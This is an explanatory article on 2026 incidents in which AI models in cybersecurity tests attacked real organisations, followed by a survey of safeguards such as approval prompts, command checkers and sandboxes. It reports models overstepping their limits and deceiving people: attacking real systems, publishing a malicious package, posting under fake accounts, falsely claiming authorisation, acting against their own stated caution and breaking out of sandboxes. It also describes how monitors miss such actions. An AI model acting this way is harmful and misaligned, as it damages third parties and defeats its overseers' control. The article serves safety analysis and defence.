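In 2026, models attacked real organisations during security tests, and their written reasoning usually described the targets as part of an exercise. The attacks still worked, because web servers process requests regardless of the sender's reasoning.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which developers run before release to measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. Developers usually turn off the filters that block such work in the finished product. The model has instructions to break into something, and any harm depends on whose machines it reaches.

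### Six runs on the open internet

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 runs. In six of those runs, a Claude model gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

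Irregular, a company that makes security tests for AI developers, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online. The prompt also did not limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

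Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves once it is online, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A more useful rate would be based only on the runs in which a model reached the internet and still hadn't found the flag.

The review also missed a batch of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, but found no other case as serious. In September, it published a much longer assessment, whose conclusions differed from those in the July post.

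### What each model took as evidence

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. In its reasoning, the model described the website and its 433 users as real, but it assumed that the business was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the site from the exercise's network. It downloaded user records, deleted an account, and stopped only when it lost access. In three other runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same business and also continued after recognising that it was real.

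Opus 4.7 therefore didn't take a live system for a simulation. Its mistake was about permission.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document that told a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the company to install it. PyPI's registration page had bot protection, and the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet." It added that publishing on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. But it then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because it didn't recognise the issuers of the websites' certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the machines' date, which was in 2026, as evidence of staging.

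A model can easily get the date wrong. Its training data ends some time before people use it, so a correct clock can look fake.

Publishing the package took most of the run. The model needed an email address, so it looked for a phone number to get one, and for money to pay for the number, before finding a free email provider that PyPI accepted. The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 systems. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. The model mistook these scanners for scripted actors in the exercise. When one system leaked its credentials, the model used them to enter that company's database.

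The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic hasn't named. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It then used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real. One website's certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but a well-known public storage folder seemed to be missing, and some replies arrived faster than the model thought possible over a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

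The research model went on to scan roughly 9,000 targets. It assumed the machines near its old target were other contestants' exercises, and broke into one company's system. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by causing a network address conflict. It tried to end the exercise, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages.

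### Could the models have known?

Anthropic checked how Mythos 5 had weighed the evidence by showing fresh copies of the model each command result from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly concluded this only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It had attributed 72% of the results to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. The research model did somewhat better, treating 31% of the evidence as real while investigating the internet, compared with 66% when fresh copies judged the same evidence.

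Part of this gap is reasonable, because the fresh copies hadn't read a prompt that described everything as a simulation. Designers of these exercises also try to make targets look realistic, so a realistic web page is weak evidence that the system is live.

Weak evidence adds up, though. Suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each sign it meets is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of a simulation start at 99 to 1, and each sign halves them. After seven signs they are

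99 / 2⁷ ≈ 0.77 to 1,

so the real internet is now the likelier explanation. The numbers are made up, and real signs aren't independent, since a very faithful replica would produce all of them together. But a model that explains away each sign and returns to 99 to 1 will never change its mind.

Mythos 5 became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model about this possibility. The share of answers acknowledging it was about 88% soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 15% by action 250, and near zero when the package went online, around action 1,400. The share then rose to about 40% after the harness compacted the transcript for the second time. The new summary may have left out some of the model's arguments that it was in a simulation, but this is only a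 guess, because the share fell just after the first compaction.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and claimed to be certain nothing was real. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when challenged. Even 5% is a high chance for an attack on a stranger's computer, since an average of five in 100 such runs would hit a real target.

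Anthropic also edited the evidence and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic strengthened the signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of trials, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. When the researchers inserted a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of trials it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

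Reminders also worked, but only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the transcript ended with a message limiting the exercise to the named systems, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed that message. A restriction can therefore lose its effect while it is still in the transcript, as well as when compaction removes it.

Opus 4.7 responded to different information. In replays of its run, it acted against the real site in about 69% of trials. A record that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the site prohibiting access reduced the figure to 23%, mostly cases where the model only read pages or data, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 claimed authorisation in 75% of its answers, but when Anthropic then asked who had granted it, the model always admitted that it had none.

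These experiments are better evidence of what changes a model's actions than of what it believes. Mythos 5 contradicted itself when questioned, and it acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found some signs of doubts that Mythos 5 didn't write down. It considers those results inconclusive, partly because one of the tools it used can produce made-up explanations.

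### Why would a model assume that the world is fake?

Many training environments are simulations, so a model that guesses it is in one during training is often right. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that guess to excuse reckless or dishonest acts. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that the environment was only a sandbox. Nobody lost money, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell a sandbox from the internet.

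Anthropic had also trained Mythos 5 without some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Weak evidence had suggested that these exercises made models lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. It later trained a version with a wider set of such exercises and scored it and the released version for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The median was 2 for the new version and 4 for the released one. This suggests that the training helps, but Anthropic didn't find a single root cause.

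### Was it an operational failure?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, putting most of the blame on the test set-up and less on the models' behavior. It admitted in the same post that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, the lengths it went to "fall short of ideal behavior."

The July view has a good argument behind it. None of the attacks would have happened if the machines had been isolated. Anthropic had told the models something false, asked them to break into a system and given them no list of permitted targets. A human contestant given the same instructions might also have attacked the first realistic target.

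But the argument shows only that the open connection was necessary for the attacks. The Opus 4.7 runs are the clearest counterexample to the rest of the claim. The model had identified the business as real, so mistaking it for a simulation can't explain why it continued. The set-up can't have been the whole cause either, because the choice of model also made a difference. When Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time.

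By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements, and it now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness. It still holds that proper isolation would have prevented them. The two positions are compatible, because the misconfiguration let the models reach other people's machines, which they then attacked out of biased reasoning and recklessness.

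The set-up also affected some of that conduct. When Anthropic told the research model that it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit but couldn't. A working way to quit might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents without any change to the models.

The September account is somewhat more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic, but the company was still investigating its own product. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and employees. Two of METR's later publications are about other matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on that August risk report. The other, a study from November, is separate from the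 investigation of the hacking incidents, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

### When the internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July. This time the testers had turned on internet access themselves so the agents could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have.

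AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them against real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

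In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent appeared to mistakenly treat the project as connected to its task. It wrote to the maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to post a favourable review, timed to look independent. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that several cases came close to causing it.

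AISI had granted internet access on purpose, so a misunderstanding about access can't explain this behaviour. The set-up contributed in other ways, because AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

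AISI was uncertain when the agents understood that their actions were real and how far they thought they were in a fictional test, and it called the evidence mixed. The deception doesn't settle the question, because an agent that misleads a maintainer may think the maintainer is a real person who could stop it, or a character in the exercise whom it has to outwit.

The 17 actions are also weaker evidence about Mythos 5 than 17 independent cases would be, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Some runs affected others, because an agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

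### Why three cases can't rank the models

Only the newest of the three models in Anthropic's July post stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic wrote that this would fit a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The warning was right, partly because the models faced different situations. Opus 4.7's target had nearly the same name as the fictional company. Mythos 5 published a package without knowing who would install it, while the research model came across a business with no link to the exercise. A model that stops when it finds an unrelated business might well continue when the target's name nearly matches the one it was given. Anthropic also found these runs by searching for intrusions, so they can't include any run in which a model reached the internet and turned back.

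One run is very little evidence in any case. A single stop in a single run is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Anthropic's replays suggest a rate near the bottom of that range. Starting from the point where the research model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions gave it the same independent chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

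1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

The decisions may not be independent, though. Anthropic points out that if they are closely correlated, the model might continue indefinitely.

A fair comparison would put every model in the same situation. Anthropic came closer to this when it gave several models the same three transcripts, each cut off just before a harmful step, and measured how often they held back. The approximate results for some of them were:

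| Model | Mythos 5's transcript | Research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that produced the transcript | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 22–27% | 47–49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 47–49% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Even here the order depends on the situation. Opus 5 always held back on one transcript and almost never on another. Each trial also lasted a single turn and began from a different model's actions, so the table doesn't show how often these models would have reached the same position on their own.

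### Do models choose differently when their text will be executed?

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests in conversation. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether such refusals carry over to a model that can act. The study used a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger payments to avoid the limit. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same requests and rules in three versions of the test. In the first, they could only write text. In the other two, they had a tool for making transfers, and the software allowed prohibited transfers in one version and blocked them in the other.

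The five kinds of request had 50 prompts each, for a total of 1,500 trials across both models and all three versions. In the table, a violation in text means advice that broke the rules, and a violation with tools means a prohibited transfer that the model attempted or completed.

| Kind of request | Llama, text | Llama, tools | Mistral, text | Mistral, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 63% | None reported | 0% |
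| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | None reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claim of special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, Llama or Mistral (the paper doesn't specify which) refused in text to transfer $2,000 because of the limit, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had the tool. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text. However, Mistral broke the rules in text in three of the five categories, and in emergencies it broke them equally often with and without tools.

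The differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of execution. A model with no tool can't make a prohibited transfer, so the experiment compares what a model advises with what it does. Adding the tool also changes the model's input and the form of its output. The results could partly reflect a tendency to use any available tool, especially since Llama broke the limit in 63% of plain requests. Both models are old and small by current standards.

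A miscalculation seems to underlie Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the blocking software stopped about half of Llama's prohibited transfers on requests that needed arithmetic. They base it on Llama attempting such transfers in 82% of cases and completing them in 41%, but the 41% comes from the version that blocked nothing. Each version had 50 prompts, so 41 completed transfers would be 82% of the unblocked trials and 41% of all 100. The apparent halving may therefore come from dividing by 100 instead of 50.

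A cleaner experiment would give a model the same tool in both conditions and change only the information about whether its calls will run. Anthropic's edited transcripts come fairly close, and the models responded differently. Mythos 5 changed its actions little until the signs of a real internet were unmistakable. The research model never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, but always did when they inserted a statement that the environment was real into its reasoning.

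The research model's answers to questions suggested much more caution than its next actions showed. Anthropic asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it answered no in 225 of 300 replies. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with its task. Usually it either argued that the targets were simulated or it narrowed its plans, so the answer and the action don't always conflict.

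Testing this behaviour safely requires a simulated environment. Anthropic built a realistic but fake internet and gave models an exercise on it that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The test therefore can't show what a model would do if it were convinced that everything was real.

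Better scores are also hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise an evaluation. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave well because it expects to be graded, or recklessly because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

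## What can stop or limit a command's effect?

Some measures can stop a harmful command before it runs. Others limit what the command's process can reach, and the rest help people find and repair the damage afterwards. The table lists them in that order.

| Measure | Effects on the local machine | Effects on other machines | Depends on the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Prevents them if the model complies | Prevents them if the model complies | Yes |
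| Human approval | Can prevent them | Can prevent them | No, but depends on the person's attention |
| Allow and deny lists | Can prevent them | Can prevent them | No |
| Automatic command checks | Can prevent them | Can prevent them | No |
| Dry runs | Show some in advance | Show some in advance | Yes, unless the harness requires one |
| File and process restrictions | Prevent those outside the permitted area | Little direct limit | No |
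| Network restrictions | Little direct limit | Prevent those on blocked machines | No |
| Credentials limited to the task | Little direct limit | Prevent those the service doesn't permit | No |
| Snapshots and separate backups | Can restore data | Can restore data, if they cover the remote system | No |
| Logs | Help people trace them | Help people trace them | No |

Each "No" assumes that the agent can't change the measure's settings.

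### Instructions and approval prompts

An instruction such as "never delete production data" is easy to write and covers cases that nobody could list in advance. But the model may not follow it, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

An approval prompt makes the harness wait for a person's answer before it runs the command. The protection depends on the person reading the prompt, and evidence from 2026 suggests that many people don't.

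Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

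The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. But smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

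Asking the user to approve commands doesn't always prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to approve `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run.

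### Lists and automatic checks

An allow list names commands that can run without approval. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex documentation, describes a setting in which only known-safe read-only commands run automatically and Codex asks about the rest. An allow list tends to interrupt the user too often, but it can also be too broad, because a rule that permits Python permits every Python script. Claude Code ignores such broad rules while auto mode is on. A deny list blocks the commands it names and lets the others run, so it misses any danger that its author didn't foresee.

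More elaborate checks estimate what a command would do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a program that first puts each shell command into a standard form, without running it. It then gives the command four scores, for the kind of action, the files involved, any match with 139 known risky patterns, and the command's structure. The total is

score = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure.

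CARE lets a command run if its score is below 0.15 and blocks it if the score is 0.35 or above. In between, CARE blocks commands with strong evidence against them and uses a language model to judge the others. The score for files depends on whether the command reads or writes them. Reading `/etc/os-release`, which identifies the operating system, scores low, but adding a line to `/etc/profile`, which shells run at login, scores high.

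CARE's main test used 549 commands that had been kept out of tuning. The 220 dangerous ones came mostly from collections of simulated attacks, and the 329 safe ones mostly from NL2Bash, a public collection of commands with English descriptions. CARE blocked 167 of the dangerous commands (75.9%) and three of the safe ones (0.9%). Checking a command took 2.32 milliseconds on average. Only 23 commands went to the language model, but checking these took much longer, so the slowest 1% of checks took about 50 milliseconds or more.

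In the version without a language model, making the first threshold stricter, from 0.15 to 0.10, raised detection from 75.9% to 96.8% but also raised false alarms from 1.8% to 23.1%.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most commands are safe. Liu and colleagues give an example of 10,000 commands, 1% of them dangerous. CARE would block 76 of the dangerous commands, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes. On other test data, its false-alarm rate was between 8.1% and 13.0%, partly because the researchers had included safe commands that look dangerous. In the example, a 10% rate would mean blocking 990 safe commands. In a separate test on 300 ordinary tasks, though, CARE blocked only one harmless command, and the share of tasks solved was 57.0%, compared with 57.3% without it.

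CARE receives the command and some information about file locations, but not the user's request or the earlier steps. It therefore can't distinguish a `terraform destroy` that the user wants in a test project from one that would be disastrous in a live project.

Auto mode's check also receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

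### Can rules improve from their mistakes?

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, describe a way to revise hand-written safety rules. The program starts with the existing rules and records of past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the runs that the rules got wrong, looks for conditions that separate missed dangers from false alarms, and tests possible edits. It keeps the best edit and repeats the process. If a rule against destructive file operations wrongly blocks the removal of temporary files, for example, AutoSpec can change it to

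block if (destructive operation) and not (temporary file).

People can read the new rule and correct it if necessary.

The researchers used 191 runs of Python code, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 runs of simulated household robots. They report F1 scores of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs found with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. But the published error counts for code imply 48 unsafe runs in AutoSpec's test and 38 in the test of the original rules, so the two tests can't have used the same set of runs.

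In a second, more reliable experiment, AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the code runs, and the researchers tested them on the other 30%, or about 57 runs. The rules found 91.7% of the unsafe runs and raised no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.957. The test was still small, and it may have been easy because GPT-5.1-Codex generated the safe runs from prompts designed to avoid triggering the conditions that the rules check. Learning the code rules took about 20 seconds, but this can happen separately, so it needn't delay the agent. Ma and colleagues don't report how long the finished rules take to check a command.

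The AutoSpec paper suggests using people's answers to approval prompts as labels, but in its experiments people labelled the runs deliberately. If users approve dangerous commands as often as Anthropic's testers did, these labels could lead AutoSpec to weaken correct rules.

### Dry runs

A dry run lists what a command would change without changing it. For instance, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete, and `terraform plan -destroy` lists the cloud resources that `terraform destroy` would remove. A person can then judge the effects instead of guessing them from the command.

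Terraform can also save a plan and later apply exactly that plan. It rejects the saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed in the meantime. A harness can require this procedure and block any plan that would delete a database, so the check doesn't depend on the model choosing to run it.

Many commands, including `rm`, have no dry run, and a long plan is easy to skim. People may still pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, these plans outline work rather than list changes as Terraform's do, and a user may reject one because they prefer another approach.

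### How an operating system refuses a write or a connection

Suppose Ana runs Codex on Linux, and the model requests a directory outside her project folder:

```
$ mkdir /home/ana/report
mkdir: cannot create directory '/home/ana/report': Read-only file system
[exit code 1]
```

Ana's account could normally create this directory, but Codex starts the shell inside bubblewrap, a Linux program that can make folders read-only for the processes inside it. When `mkdir` makes its system call, the kernel finds that the location is read-only for this process and returns an error. `mkdir` prints the message and exits, and the harness gives the model the result as an observation. The model can then choose a folder inside the project or ask for permission. Any programs the command starts have the same restrictions.

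Windows had no ready-made sandbox that suited Codex, so OpenAI built one, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. Windows allows a write only if both the account running the command and a separate identity created for the sandbox have permission. The sandbox identity can write in the project folder, but not in protected parts of it such as `.git`, which holds the project's version history.

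OpenAI's first attempt to block network access on Windows changed settings that many programs check before they connect. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because some programs don't use those settings. In the current version, commands run under a special Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from that account. Setting this up requires administrator rights, but the block also applies to programs that don't check the settings.

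When a sandbox blocks a connection, the program's error can look like a server failure, and the model may mistake it for one. A harness can prevent this by adding a note that the sandbox blocked the request. Similarly, when Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the model receives the reason as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

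When auto mode blocks a command, no process has started, so nothing has changed. A sandbox refuses individual operations while a command runs, so a script may delete files inside the project before it fails to write outside. The sandbox also doesn't prevent unwanted work in the permitted folder. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed in the workspace but did more than they were asked to do.

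### Tools outside the sandbox

As Bolin notes, Codex's sandbox doesn't cover tools from MCP servers. Suppose a user leaves network access off for shell commands but connects Codex to an MCP server that manages a cloud database. The operating system blocks the connection if the model requests `curl`. But if the model calls the server's tool for deleting a database, Codex passes the request to the MCP server, which may have its own network access and credentials. The sandbox has no shell command to restrict, so the deletion can go ahead unless the MCP server or the database provider rejects it.

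According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex always requires approval before calling a tool labelled "destructive". This helps only if the tool's maker has labelled it correctly and the reviewer makes a good decision.

### Limiting destinations and credentials

Network access for Codex's shell commands is off by default. A user can turn it on and restrict it to a list of domains. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to *Running Codex safely*. These restrictions need testing, because in the misconfigured evaluations the models were online although their prompt described them as offline.

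A list of allowed domains limits which machines an agent can contact, but not what it can ask them to do. If an agent needs a cloud provider's API to read logs, the same address may also accept requests to delete servers. A token without permission to delete servers can prevent the deletion, because the provider checks the token's permissions and rejects the request with an error such as "403 Forbidden". This applies whether `curl` or an MCP server sends the token.

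The agent shouldn't choose its own permissions. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude requested a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the request.

An agent may not need a credential. In the cloud version of Codex, a set-up phase can use secrets and the network to install software. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. This arrangement suits a programming task whose tests run locally, but not a task that has to change a live service.

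### Snapshots, backups and logs

Version control is often enough to undo a command's changes to project files. OpenAI advises users to save their work in git before giving Codex a task, and to commit often so they can reverse changes in small steps. The default sandbox makes `.git` read-only, so the agent's commands can't ordinarily alter the saved history.

A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment. It is quick to restore, but deleting the original may delete the snapshot too, as in Grigorev's case. A separate backup is safer if it is in another cloud account and the agent has no credentials for it. With nightly backups, a deletion at a random time loses 12 hours of changes on average. Someone also has to practise restoring the data, because a backup job can fail for months without anyone noticing.

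Logs help people work out what to restore. Codex can export a record of approval decisions and tool results, but this is off by default, so a team has to turn it on before anything goes wrong. If an agent leaks a password or token, the owner of that credential can revoke it after finding the leak in a log.

### Interruption and protection

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that letting commands run automatically inside a sandbox cut the number of approval prompts by 84%. At that rate, 200 prompts would fall to 32, and reading them for ten seconds each would take about five minutes instead of 33. Fewer prompts should help people stay attentive, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

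In the same study, the testers rejected just six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed. If every command had also needed the testers' routine approval, 943 of the 1,053 would have been blocked, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% that auto mode blocked alone.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and its August post still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Such changes are rare enough for a person to examine properly. If the model requests `mkdir report` inside a sandboxed project, an approval prompt adds almost no protection, because the user can easily delete the directory. Before `terraform destroy` runs on a live system, it is worth taking several minutes to check the list of resources and the date of the last backup.
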